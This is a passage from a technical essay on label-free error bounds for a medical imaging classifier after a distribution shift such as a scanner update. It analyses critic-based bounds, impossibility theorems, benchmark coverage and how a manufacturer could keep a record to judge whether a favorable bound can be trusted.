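A different formula for the sampling term could lower the bound more. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest variation that the range of scores permits. In the smaller sample, at least 90% of the source images and 97% of the target images score zero, so the actual variation is much lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) mentions the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variation, as an alternative to Hoeffding's in a related calculation. Applying it separately to the source and target images, with half of the 1% risk assigned to each, gives a sampling term of at most about 4.1 points and an error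 bound of 13.1%.

The normal approximation, which assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, gives only about 1.4 points. The bound would then be 10.4%, and the device would pass. This approximation is usually good with thousands of independent images, but it lacks the strict guarantee of the other two formulas. A manufacturer could reasonably choose any of the three, so the surveillance plan should also specify the formula before an alarm.

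### Leaving out the sampling term

Without the sampling term, the result for the invented device is 9% with either sample. This is well below the ceiling, but it is an estimate, not a bound. If the critic's discrepancy equaled that of the true labeling, the result would be below the true error in about half of all samples.

Rosenfeld and Garg also tested their method without the term. It predicted error well on average, but its coverage fell from 98.9% to 75.6% for classifiers trained in the usual ways. Coverage is the share of tested shifts in which the true error did not exceed the predicted limit. The manufacturer would need the full bound to accept the device.

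### Bounds with other inputs

Other methods use different information about the shift instead of a critic. Group-wise methods rely on known groups of patients. For example, *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates performance on unlabeled data with confidence bands, but needs a correct model of the shift and enough overlap between the old and new populations. Density-ratio methods, such as the one in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, use the ratio of each kind of input's current frequency to its earlier frequency, and require a limit on that ratio. Transport bounds, such as the one in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), combine a limit on how far the inputs have moved with a limit on how quickly the model's loss (a measure of its mistakes) can change as an input changes.

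## The assumption that unlabeled data cannot check

With 20,000 images from before the scanner update and 20,000 from after, the critic's error bound for the invented device is 11.4%, just below the 12% ceiling. The bound is valid only if the device's discrepancy with the true diagnoses is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic, and no number of unlabeled images can confirm this.

### Two worlds with the same images

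In two hypothetical worlds, hospitals take the same 10,000 images after the update, pixel for pixel, and only the patients differ. The device is a fixed program, so it gives the same answers in both.

In the benign world, the new software makes the images slightly sharper and hides nothing. In the harmful world, it smooths away the edge of the lung in the images of 300 patients with a collapsed lung, and the device does not flag them. It also sharpens skin folds in the images of 300 healthy patients until the folds look like the edge of a lung, and the device flags those patients instead.

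| Per 10,000 new images | Benign world | Harmful world |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 500 | 500 |
| Collapsed lungs found | 400 | 100 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 700 | 1,000 |
| True error | 8% | 14% |
| Critic's bound | 11.4% | 11.4% |

A label-free method can use the labeled old images, the unlabeled new images and anything computed from them, such as the device's confidence or another model's answers. All of this is the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same bound in both or, if it makes random choices, returns each possible bound with the same probability in both. The critic's bound is correct in the benign world and wrong in the harmful one.

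A more cautious method would not solve the problem. To be valid with 99% confidence in the harmful world, it would have to return at least 14% in 99% of samples. It would then return at least 14% just as often in the benign world, so a perfectly good device would almost never pass. The images are also consistent with a world in which all of the device's new answers are wrong, where a valid method has to return 100%. Without an assumption about the labels, the only valid bound is therefore 100%, which is useless.

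Collecting more images would not help tell the two worlds apart, because the images would still match. Knowing how common collapsed lungs are would not help either, since 5% of patients have one in both worlds. CT scans of the flagged patients would soon tell the worlds apart, because 36% of these patients have a collapsed lung in the benign world and 9% in the harmful one.

Assuming covariate shift does not exclude the harmful world if the new software leaves a trace in every image. Covariate shift requires an image to have the same chance of showing a collapsed lung before and after the update, but none of the new images could have occurred before, so there is no earlier chance to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when source and target inputs do not fully overlap.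 A single labeling rule could give the old images their known labels and the new images the labels of either world. Both worlds would then satisfy covariate shift, even though a radiologist would say that in the harmful one, healthy-looking images now come from sick patients.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that if some target cases are of a kind that never occurs in the source data, two problems can agree on everything observed in the source and still have different target labels. Researchers often assume that there are no such cases. An earlier version of Chen and Xia's work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), lists examples of this assumption from several fields, including "positivity" in causal inference and "support overlap" in importance sampling. For the invented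 device, the assumption would mean that any image taken after the update could also have appeared before it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved related limits for learning. In their setting, a method receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data and must produce a classifier for the target. They considered covariate shift and two other assumptions:

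- **Similar inputs:** the source and target inputs look alike to classifiers of the permitted type.
- **Low joint error:** at least one classifier of that type makes few mistakes on source and target data combined.

They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that, for any learning method and any amount of data, some labeling rule satisfies both assumptions and still makes the method fail. With probability at least one half, the resulting classifier is wrong on at least half of the target cases, which is no better than flipping a coin.

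The survey gives an example in which the source and target inputs are similar and covariate shift holds. Each case is a position on a line from 0 to 1. Source cases are at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and all are healthy. Target cases are at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and all have the disease. The permitted classifiers cut the line at one point and call everything to the left diseased. These classifiers can hardly distinguish the two sets of positions, and covariate shift holds because no position occurs in both. Yet the best classifier for the source is wrong on at least 99% of the target cases.

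Although the theorems concern learning a new classifier and the invented device already exists, they also limit label-free evaluation. If a method could accurately measure the target error of every permitted classifier without target labels, anyone could learn successfully by picking the classifier with the lowest error. So where the theorems rule out such learning even though a good classifier exists, they also rule out such measurement. Pouget and colleagues cite this work to explain why nobody can ensure that their filter's estimates of correctness are calibrated on target data without specific assumptions about the shift.

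The theorems leave several possibilities open, one of which is that the inputs are similar and the joint error is low. Those two conditions are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known bound of this kind, which is the sum of the source error, a measure of the difference between the inputs, and the joint error. Unlabeled data can be used to estimate the difference between the inputs but not the joint error, which the survey calls "nonestimable".

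The theorems also prove only that a bad labeling rule exists. They do not show that hospitals often encounter one, and a particular scanner update may well be harmless. The theorems do not apply to methods that have target labels.

Unlabeled data can still be valuable. The survey describes a problem that no amount of labeled source data can solve without target inputs, because only the target inputs show which kinds of cases now occur. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which most of the data can be unlabeled. They also proved that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible radiographs is enormous.

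### Whether the critic's bound is circular

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms. The bound limits the target error to the source error plus the critic's discrepancy, while the target error always equals the source error plus the true labeling's discrepancy. Subtracting the source error from both sides leaves:

discrepancy between the device and the true labeling ≤ discrepancy between the device and the critic

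For the invented device, the critic's discrepancy is 1 point, so the assumption means that the scanner update raised the error by no more than about 1 point. A manufacturer that presents the bound as proof that the error has barely risen therefore seems to be arguing in a circle.

The argument is circular, and the bound adds nothing, if the manufacturer's only reason to believe the assumption is that the device still seems to work. But the manufacturer could have a general reason, formed before anyone trained a critic, to think that true diagnoses rarely differ from a device's answers more than the worst simple rule does. The critic's result would then be new information. If the discrepancy had been 10 points, the same belief would have given a bound of 20.4% and led the manufacturer to collect labels.

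Rosenfeld and Garg offer a general reason to accept the assumption. If every reasonably simple labeling rule that roughly fits the source labels implies that the device has a low error on the target data, then a low error is more likely than a very complex true rule. They add that the worst possible shift would make every answer wrong, which hardly ever happens. Earlier experiments also suggest that a simple rule based on a network's existing features can still classify well after a shift. The true rule can be complex, as long as some simple rule has at least as large a discrepancy.

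This is a sensible argument about what is likely, but it depends on what counts as simple. Here, a simple rule is a weighted sum of features that the network learned from old images. The harmful world has a simple physical cause in the new software, which blurs some thin lines and sharpens others. But its labels are not simple in this sense, because the hidden collapsed lungs look like healthy lungs and no weighting of the features picks them out. An engineer who knew that the update included strong noise reduction might not consider the harmful world far-fetched, though someone who knew only the features would.

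To stress-test the assumption, Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the target images within fixed limits, choosing changes that would drive the bound and the true error as far apart as possible. They concluded that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice. The changes caused by a scanner update are not chosen to widen that gap, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the assumption fails in hospitals.

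With target labels, the manufacturer can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. The assumption is confirmed if the measured target error is below the source error plus the critic's discrepancy by more than chance could plausibly explain. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to shifts with at least 500 target images, allowing a one-in-a-million risk of a mistake. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts when the critic used the network's internal features and for 25.7% when it used only the final scores. The test was inconclusive for the other shifts.

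The test is hardest to pass when the critic's discrepancy is small, which is also when the bound is most favorable. With 20,000 labeled images of each kind, the hypothetical device would need a measured target error of at most 3.7%, less than half its validation error. In any case, a manufacturer with 20,000 labeled target images could count the device's mistakes directly.

Rosenfeld and Garg also looked for a warning sign that needs no target labels. They noticed that a critic with too few features learns slowly and unevenly. Their "validity score" is the critic's highest agreement with the device on source images, divided by the sum of its starting agreement and the sizes of all the rises and falls before that peak. If agreement goes from 50% to 80% to 98%, the score is 98 ÷ (50 + 30 + 18) = 1. If it drops back to 60% after reaching 80% and then rises to 98%, the score is 98 ÷ (50 + 30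 + 20 + 38) ≈ 0.71. Low scores tended to go with error bounds that were too low. The score can help detect an overly restricted critic, but it would be the same in the benign and harmful worlds.

### What each kind of bound assumes

Other methods avoid the critic assumption but make different assumptions about the labels. Unlabeled data can test part of each one.

| Basis of the method | Main assumption | What unlabeled data can partly test | What they cannot test |
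|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (Rosenfeld and Garg) | The true labeling has no larger a discrepancy with the device than the critic has | Whether the critic trained well and had enough features | Whether the true labels are worse than the critic |
| Critic with overlap (Mishra and Liu) | The same, outside the overlap; where old and new inputs overlap, the device errs no more often than before | How much the inputs overlap | The device's error in the overlap |
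| Input divergence (Ben-David and colleagues) | Some permitted classifier has a low joint error | How different the inputs look to permitted classifiers | The joint error |
| Density ratios | Covariate shift, with overlapping inputs and limited ratios | Overlap and the size of the ratios | Whether each input still has the same chance of each label |
| Label shift | Only the frequency of each diagnosis changes | Whether the new inputs fit a mixture of the old diagnoses | Whether each diagnosis still looks the same |
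| Predicted correctness (Pouget and colleagues) | The margin allows for any overestimate of accuracy on target data | Whether the new cases resemble a subgroup of the old ones | The overestimate on target data |
| Transport (Chen and Xia) | The model's loss changes only gradually with the input and the label, and concept shift is limited | How far the inputs have moved | How much the labels have changed |

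These partial tests are better at ruling a method out than at justifying it. If a classifier can separate every new image from every old one, the inputs do not overlap and a density-ratio bound has no basis. If the classifier can't separate them, the inputs probably overlap, but the diagnoses could still have changed.

A label-shift model can fit the unlabeled data perfectly and still be wrong. In the harmful world, 5% of the new images look like collapsed lungs and 95% look healthy, the same mixture as in validation. The model's estimates would therefore show no change, with sensitivity still at 80%, when it was really 20%.

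Mishra and Liu support their overlap assumption with experiments on randomly generated data, in which the device's error in the overlap stayed about the same. Old and new cases in those experiments followed the same labeling rule. If that rule changes, the error can rise in the overlap as easily as anywhere else.

Chen and Xia define concept shift in a way that works even when old and new inputs do not overlap. They pair each new case mainly with nearby old ones and measure how much the labels differ within the pairs. But estimating this difference takes labels for both old and new cases, so the hospital would still need new diagnoses.

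### When training lowers the bound but not the error

Developers sometimes use domain-adversarial training to prepare a classifier for new (target) data. The classifier learns to diagnose labeled source images while a second network learns to distinguish source images from target images using the classifier's internal representation. The training rewards the classifier for making this distinction difficult, so the representations of source and target images eventually become similar.

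This training also limits the critic's discrepancy. Anyone can turn a critic into a detector of new images by guessing that an image is new whenever the critic disagrees with the device. With equal numbers of old and new images, the share of correct guesses is:

(1 + discrepancy) ÷ 2

Suppose a critic disagrees with the device on 2% of old images and 62% of new ones, a discrepancy of 60 points. A detector that guesses an image is new whenever the two disagree is right for 98% of the old images and 62% of the new ones, or 80% overall if there are equal numbers of each. If the training leaves no such detector right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points.

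This limit does not apply to the patients' diagnoses, because the training changes how the network represents the images and has no effect on who has a collapsed lung. The device's error could therefore still have risen by 30 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this problem from their assumption and confirmed it with two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN. When the critic used only the classifier's final scores (logits), the bound held in 75% of cases, although its formula allowed only a 1% risk of failure by chance. When it failed, it understated the error by an average of 5.3 points. Giving the critic all the internal features raised coverage to 100%, but the average gap between the bound and the true error grew from 9 to 19 points. The invented device's validation error is only 4 points below its ceiling, so it would rarely pass with bounds that loose.

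A quantity becomes weaker evidence once someone has optimized it. A manufacturer could mistakenly rely on such a quantity even without domain-adversarial training, for example by comparing 10 repaired versions of the device and releasing the one with the lowest bound. After a scanner update, it might add a filter that makes new images look like old ones. The filter would lower the critic's discrepancy and probably stop the input monitor's alarm, but it could not restore a lung edge that the scanner software had already removed. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that making inputs look similar "cannot create labels where there is no source information". A manufacturer that has used the discrepancy, or something close to it, to design or select a repair should test the result with target labels.

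### Evidence from the cause of the shift

Evidence for or against the assumption often has to come from outside the images, so finding out what caused the shift is important.

After a scanner update, the main question is whether the new software preserves the signs of a collapsed lung. The manufacturer may be able to explain which processing steps changed and provide images of test objects with thin lines. If the hospital has kept the raw measurements of earlier patients with known diagnoses, the best check is to reprocess them with the new software. The diagnoses stay the same, so the hospital can count the device's mistakes on images in the new style. Cai and colleagues' ultrasound study made a similar comparison by measuring the same patients with both software versions. If the raw measurements are gone, the case for the assumption depends much more on the manufacturer's description.

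Suppose bedside images rise from 20% to 50% of all images, and the device's validation error was 12% on bedside images and 7% on the rest. The average error was 8% on the original mixture and would be 9.5% on the new one. This calculation is a simple use of density ratios, since it weights each kind of old case by its share of the new data. It is reasonable if the new bedside patients resemble the old ones. But if the hospital starts to examine children and the validation data contain only adults, there are no old cases to reweight.

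Reweighting can also do harm. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs of learning problems with indistinguishable training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result for one and badly damages it for the other. In the survey's version of the problem that reweighting helps, the ordinary classifier is wrong on every target example, and reweighting reduces the error to almost zero. Without target labels, a developer cannot tell which of the two problems they have.

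Suppose a hospital changes its diagnostic standard to count very small collapsed lungs that are visible only on CT. The share of patients diagnosed with the condition rises from 5% to 10%, and the device misses all the additional cases. Its error rises from 8% to 13%, even though the radiographs have not changed.

The critic's bound is then as low as it can be, because old and new images have the same distribution. Any critic disagrees with the device equally often on both, so its true discrepancy is zero. With 20,000 images of each kind, the bound is about 10.4%, and the device passes even though its error is above the ceiling. The manufacturer would have to learn about the change from the hospital, so hospitals should report changes in diagnostic criteria just as they report new scanner software.

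Density ratios fail here for the same reason. If every kind of image is as common as before, every ratio is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that give an answer only when it seems reliable enough. When requests outside a system's scope became more common, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The team found that density ratios contained "no corrective signal" when the inputs stayed the same and only the outcomes changed.

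Fresh labels could still repair the system after a change in outcomes, but it then answered fewer requests. At a shift severity of 5%, they restored the share of correct answers to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests it answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5% within 2,000 probes.

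### Adding doubt to the stated risk

The bound's δ covers only unlucky samples, but the bound can also fail because its assumption is false. The full risk therefore has two parts:

P(true error exceeds bound) = P(error exceeds bound and assumption holds) + P(error exceeds bound and assumption fails)

The first term on the right is at most δ, because that is what the bound guarantees. The second cannot be larger than the chance that the assumption fails. Therefore:

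P(true error exceeds bound) ≤ δ + P(assumption fails)

If the manufacturer uses δ = 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the total risk is at most 11%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the assumption, so a stricter δ helps little, as the table shows.

| | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the invented device, with 20,000 images of each kind | 10.9% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
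| Limit on total risk with no doubt | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Limit on total risk with 2% doubt | 7% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Limit on total risk with 10% doubt | 15% | 11% | 10.1% |

Lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% reduces the limit on total risk by less than 1 percentage point and raises the error bound most of the way to the ceiling. Reducing the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 2% lowers that limit by 8 percentage points without changing the bound.

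Experiments show signs of the same effect. When Marchant and colleagues repeated the original tests of the critic's bound, it failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small, even with their improved training method. An assumption that is false for some shifts would produce this pattern, because the failures it causes remain however small δ becomes. Some of their models were trained with domain-adversarial methods, which may explain part of the result.

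The 10% is a judgment, not a measured frequency, and two careful people could disagree about it. An engineer who knows the update changed only the brightness of the images might put the doubt at 2%, while one who knows it added noise reduction might say 30%. The manufacturer should state its figure and the reasons for it, so that a reviewer can challenge both. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, because the assumption can be false without the error exceeding the ceiling. If the device's error has risen by 1.5 points, for example, the assumption is false, but the true error is 9.5%, below both the bound and the ceiling.

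A favorable result can also increase the doubt. Suppose the manufacturer starts with a 10% doubt that the assumption holds, and the bound falls below the ceiling in 30% of shifts where it holds and 60% of those where it fails. The second figure could easily be the higher of the two, because a critic that overlooks a problem tends to have a small discrepancy. Out of 1,000 shifts, the device would pass in 270 where the assumption holds and 60 where it fails, so the doubt after a favorable bound would be 60 ÷ 330, or about 18%.

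If a reviewer accepts at most a 5% risk that the true error exceeds the bound, and δ is 1%, the reviewer's doubt about the assumption can be no more than 4%. For the scanner update, reprocessed images from patients with known diagnoses might reduce the doubt to that level, but another 20,000 unlabeled radiographs would not.

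## What past performance says about a favorable bound

Nobody can confirm the assumption behind the critic's bound from unlabeled images. But researchers can compute the bound on old data, then use the true labels to count how often it was right. A good record would be a reason to trust the next bound if the record includes enough favorable bounds and the past shifts resemble the new one.

### The original benchmark

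Rosenfeld and Garg assembled 11 image collections. Within each, they trained classifiers on one set of images and tested them on others, such as photographs with added frost, satellite images from later years, or drawings of objects that the classifier had seen only in photographs. They computed each bound at 99% confidence and then compared it with the true error. They also ran four label-free estimators:

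- **Average confidence** uses the classifier's average confidence in its answers as an estimate of its accuracy.
- **Difference of confidences** starts from the source error and adds the drop in average confidence between source and target data.
- **Average thresholded confidence** finds a confidence level on source data and counts the target images that exceed it.
- **Confidence optimal transport** measures how much the confidence scores on target images would have to change to match the source labels.

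The table covers classifiers with ordinary training, which excludes the domain-adversarial methods that make the bound less reliable.

| Method | Coverage | Average gap between predicted and true error | Average shortfall when the prediction was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 8.4 points |
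| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Critic's bound, final scores (logits) | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Critic's bound, all features | 100% | 28.1 points | None |
| Critic's result without the sampling term, final scores | 75.6% | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |

The estimators understated the error in at least 70% of tests, while the bound almost never did. But the bound was much further from the true error on average. If the hypothetical device still had an error of 8%, a bound 15 points higher would be 23%, and the manufacturer would have to collect labels.

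Each of the seven coverage figures matches a whole number of successes out of 90, so they almost certainly come from 90 tests. A coverage of 98.9% then means that the bound held in 89 tests and failed in one, where the true error exceeded it by about 0.1 points. When Rosenfeld and Garg raised the confidence to 99.9%, the bound held in that test too, and the average gap grew to 17.4 points.

### What one failure in 90 can prove

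If the 90 tests were independent, one failure would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.2% on the failure rate. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with a failure rate five times the 1% the formula allows.

But the tests were not independent. The 90 results appear to come from 30 shifts, each tested with three training methods on the same images. Shifts within a collection also share their source images, and four of the collections draw on the same photograph database, ImageNet. The next table shows the upper limit for different numbers of independent tests.

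| What counts as one independent test | Number of tests | Upper limit after one failure | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each classifier on each shift | 90 | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Each shift | 30 | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| Each image collection | 10 | 39.4% | 25.9% |

The first row is too optimistic and the last is probably too pessimistic, because shifts in the same collection can affect a classifier quite differently.

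The high coverage also depended on the sampling term, which reduced the number of results that were too low from 22 of the 90 to one. Without the term, those 22 were too low by an average of 7.2 points. The term is meant to allow for chance variation, but with small samples it is large enough to hide the effect of a false assumption too. Some shifts had only 68 target images, which makes the term at least 18 points. For the invented device, with 20,000 images of each kind, the term is only 2.4 points, so a shortfall of 7 points would make the bound wrong. Many of the 22 shortfalls may have been due to chance, so we can't tell from them how often the assumption was false. But the 98.9% coverage was achieved with large sampling terms, and it can't be assumed for a device with a small one.

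In Mishra and Liu's 91 repeat tests, the original bound again failed only once, this time by 1.7 points. Their own version, which discounts disagreement on new images that resemble old ones, reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But it failed in six tests (6.6%), although its formula also allowed only 1%. They suspect that it sometimes overestimates how much the old and new images overlap. A manufacturer may be tempted to use the tighter version because more devices would pass, even though it failed more often.

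### A training flaw that spares devices with two answers

The record also depends on how well researchers trained their critics. A critic's discrepancy is a count of disagreements, which changes in jumps, so training software cannot improve it gradually. Researchers instead minimize a smooth loss that penalizes the critic for disagreeing with the device on source images and for agreeing with it on target images.

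Marchant and colleagues proved that when there are more than two classes, the critic that minimizes either of two earlier losses of this kind may not have the largest discrepancy. This holds even with unlimited data and a critic of any complexity.

Consider a kind of image that is slightly more common in the target data than in the source data. The critic should disagree with the device on it, because the extra disagreement on target data outweighs the extra disagreement on source data. Suppose the critic is undecided between K classes. The source part of the loss then pulls it toward the device's answer with a strength of (K − 1)/K times the image's source frequency. The target part of Rosenfeld and Garg's loss pulls it away with a strength of 1/2 times the target frequency. Training therefore leads the critic to disagree only if:

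source frequency ÷ target frequency < K ÷ (2K − 2)

The threshold should be 1. With ten classes it is 0.56, so the critic wrongly agrees with the device on images that are, say, 80% as common in the source data as in the target data. This makes the measured discrepancy too small, and therefore the bound too. The other loss, from a shift detector, has a threshold of 1 ÷ (K − 1) for K classes, which is only 0.11 with ten classes.

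Both formulas give exactly 1 when there are two classes, so the flaw does not affect the invented device, but it would affect one that sorts skin lesions into seven types.

Marchant and colleagues propose a new loss for the target part. It penalizes only the probability that the critic gives to the device's answer, however the critic divides the rest. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and trained model, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's. Among models with domain-adversarial training, it reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6.

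Even with the new loss, the bounds failed more often than the stated rate when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess among their ordinarily trained classifiers. The new loss can also do worse than the old one. For one shift between subtypes of objects, the true error was 46.5%. The new loss gave a bound of 44.2%, which was too low, while the old loss gave a valid bound of 48.4%.

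Marchant and colleagues also tested the bound on images altered to make it fail. They used eight image collections and ordinary training, and changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The table shows the results for a classifier that sorted everyday photographs with changed color saturation into ten classes.

| Share of target images altered | True error | Bound with the earlier loss | Bound with the new loss |
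|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| 12.5% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 34.0% |
| 25% | 17.1% | 14.0% | 31.5% |
| 50% | 29.0% | 14.3% | 31.6% |

The true error more than tripled, while the bound with the earlier loss fell slightly. The team ran each attack only once and warns against relying on results for single shifts. But overall, the bounds also increasingly understated the error as the share of altered images grew, and those with the new loss failed least often. Very small changes to images can therefore raise the error without raising the bound.

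### Why coverage is not the risk after a favorable bound

Coverage includes every shift in the benchmark, even those with bounds too high to justify keeping a device in use. A bound of 100% always counts as a success because the true error can't exceed it, but it provides no useful information. In Marchant and colleagues' tests, the new loss gave a bound of 100% for all three unaltered shifts in a collection of office and household objects, where the true errors ranged from 25% to 62%.

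A manufacturer acts only on favorable bounds, meaning those below its ceiling, so it needs to know how often those bounds fail. Suppose 18 of the 90 bounds in the original benchmark (20%) had been favorable, and the one failure was among them. The failure rate among favorable bounds would be 1 in 18, or 5.6%, compared with 1.1% overall. Even if the 18 tests were independent, the upper confidence limit on that 5.6% would be about 24%.

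A bound can fail without leading anyone to accept a harmful shift. If the bound for the invented device is 10% and the true error is 11%, the bound has failed, but the error is still below the device's ceiling. In this example, the shift is therefore harmful in at most 5.6% of the cases where the bound is favorable.

The 20% is an assumption, because the benchmark had no error ceilings. With the invented device's 4-point margin, the share would probably be much smaller. The photographs with changed color saturation were among the mildest shifts in Marchant and colleagues' tests. Even on the unaltered images, the critic's discrepancy with the earlier loss was 4.4 points, which exceeds the margin before the sampling term is added. Few, if any, of the bounds in the published tests would therefore have kept a device like this one in use.

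### From a record to a risk

Suppose 20% of a hospital's shift alarms come from harmful shifts, and the bound is favorable for 60% of benign shifts and 5% of harmful ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, the bound would be favorable for 480 of the 800 benign shifts and 10 of the 200 harmful ones. The chance that a shift with a favorable bound is harmful is then 10 ÷ 490, or about 2%. If the bound were favorable for 25% of harmful shifts instead of 5%, the chance would be 50 ÷ 530, or about 9%.

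| Per 1,000 alarms, 200 of them harmful | Favorable for 5% of harmful shifts | Favorable for 25% of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign shifts with a favorable bound | 480 | 480 |
| Harmful shifts with a favorable bound | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of harm after a favorable bound | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Coverage, if no other bounds fail | 99% | 95% |

The chance of harm is more than four times as high in the second column, although the difference in coverage looks small. We cannot distinguish the two cases from one failure in 90 tests, because the upper limit on the failure rate would be 5.2% even if all the tests were independent.

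A favorable result is less reassuring when the bound is loose and seldom passes benign shifts. If the bound passes only 10% of them, the chance of harm after a favorable result rises to 11% in the first column and 38% in the second.

The two figures also depend on the share of alarms that come from harmful shifts. If that share were half and the bound still passed 60% of benign shifts, the figures would be 8% and 29%. A hospital that knows the cause of an alarm should use the share for that kind of cause, which may be low for a change in brightness and high for new noise reduction.

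A reviewer can also start from an acceptable level of risk. With the original 20% and 60%, a reviewer who tolerates a 5% chance of harm after a favorable bound could accept a method that wrongly passes up to about 13% of harmful shifts. But to show that the true figure is below 13%, the manufacturer would need a record of harmful shifts like those its device may encounter.

### Whether photographs are a fair comparison

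A failure rate from a group of past cases (a reference class) is useful for the next case only if the past cases are similar enough to it. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that whether to trust a method because it has worked in every observed setting is a centuries-old problem, and they cite the philosopher David Hume. They answer that the bound's assumption is simple enough for users to anticipate when it will fail, as Rosenfeld and Garg did for domain-adversarial training.

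Some of the benchmark shifts are reasonably close to a scanner update. In Marchant and colleagues' tests, heavy pixelation removed detail from photographs and raised a classifier's error to 32%. The bound with the earlier loss was 48%, so it did not understate the error. On satellite images from two later periods, which reflected real changes over time, the errors were 42% and 47%. The bounds were 71% and 75%, which were valid but very loose.

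Mishra and Liu also tested a two-class classifier that labeled online comments as toxic or not toxic. Its error was about 25% on the source comments and 35% on comments that mentioned Black people. The original bound was about 42% and the tighter version about 37%. With a 4-point margin, the ceiling would have been 29%. Both bounds were above that, as was the actual error, so using either bound would have correctly led to withholding acceptance.

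Unlike the device, most of the benchmark classifiers choose among many classes, and few start with an error as low as 8%. Pixelating a picture of a frog doesn't change its correct label, so nothing in those tests corresponds to a hospital changing its definition of a disease. The benchmarks also measure only total error, so even a bound that held in every test would provide little evidence about missed collapsed lungs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* warns, about a related kind of guarantee, that success overall need not mean success for each class.

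One of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments gives an idea of how well an estimator's past performance carries over to new data. They made the four estimators more cautious, choosing the adjustment that gave the desired coverage on all the collections except one. They then tested the adjusted estimators on the remaining collection, and repeated this for each collection.

| Coverage they aimed for | Coverage on the collections left out |
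|---|---|
| 90% | 87.8% to 91.1% |
| 95% | 91.1% to 94.4% |
| 99% | 95.6% to 97.8% |

At the strictest setting, predictions failed two to four times as often as intended, and when they failed, they understated the error by 4 to 15 points on average. The experiment tested estimators, and the critic's bound needs no such adjustment. But the experiment shows that a safety allowance based on past shifts can be too small for new ones, even when all the data are ordinary images. Radiographs differ from photographs much more than collections of photographs differ from one another.

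### The shortage of medical tests

Tests on medical data would be a better reference class, but few exist for label-free error bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg's setup includes one medical dataset, Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes. The classifier learns to recognize tumors in images from three hospitals and is then tested on images from two others, so the shift resembles one a real device might encounter.

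The published coverage probably does not include these lymph node images. Rosenfeld and Garg list 32 shifts, which would give 96 tests with three training methods. Their coverage figures imply 90 tests, which matches the 30 shifts left without the two from Camelyon17. Mishra and Liu's list of the data that Rosenfeld and Garg released also has 30 shifts and no lymph node images. Marchant and colleagues included Camelyon17 in their replication but pooled its results with the rest. They left it out of the tests with altered images because the old and new losses are equivalent when there are only two classes.

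Other medical tests concern detectors. Marchant and colleagues used their loss in a detector of harmful shifts and tested it on heart disease records with five levels of severity. They scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a shifted batch above an unshifted one. With 10 patients per batch, the score was 0.82 with the earlier loss and 0.91 with theirs. With 50, it was almost perfect with either. The D3M detector of Nguyen and colleagues has been tested more extensively on medical data, including hospital records, but it raises alarms rather than bounding error.

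The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes label-free monitoring as comparing a model's recent outputs with earlier ones, for example its confidence or how often it gives each answer. Such a comparison does not bound the model's error, and neither do the performance estimators that researchers have tested on chest X-rays and skin images.

### What a manufacturer's own log would add

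The device's own history is the most relevant record. After each alarm, the manufacturer could log the cause of the shift, the bound from the method fixed in its surveillance plan, and the error it later measured with labels.

The log must include measured errors for shifts with favorable bounds. If the manufacturer collects labels only after unfavorable bounds, it can never discover that it accepted a harmful shift, and the log will show no such mistakes however unreliable the bound is. If labeling data from every shift is too expensive, the manufacturer can label data from a random sample of the shifts with favorable bounds.

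Such a log takes a long time to become convincing. The table covers the case where the alarms are independent and every shift with a favorable bound turned out to be benign.

| Favorable bounds checked, none harmful | 95% upper limit on the share that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
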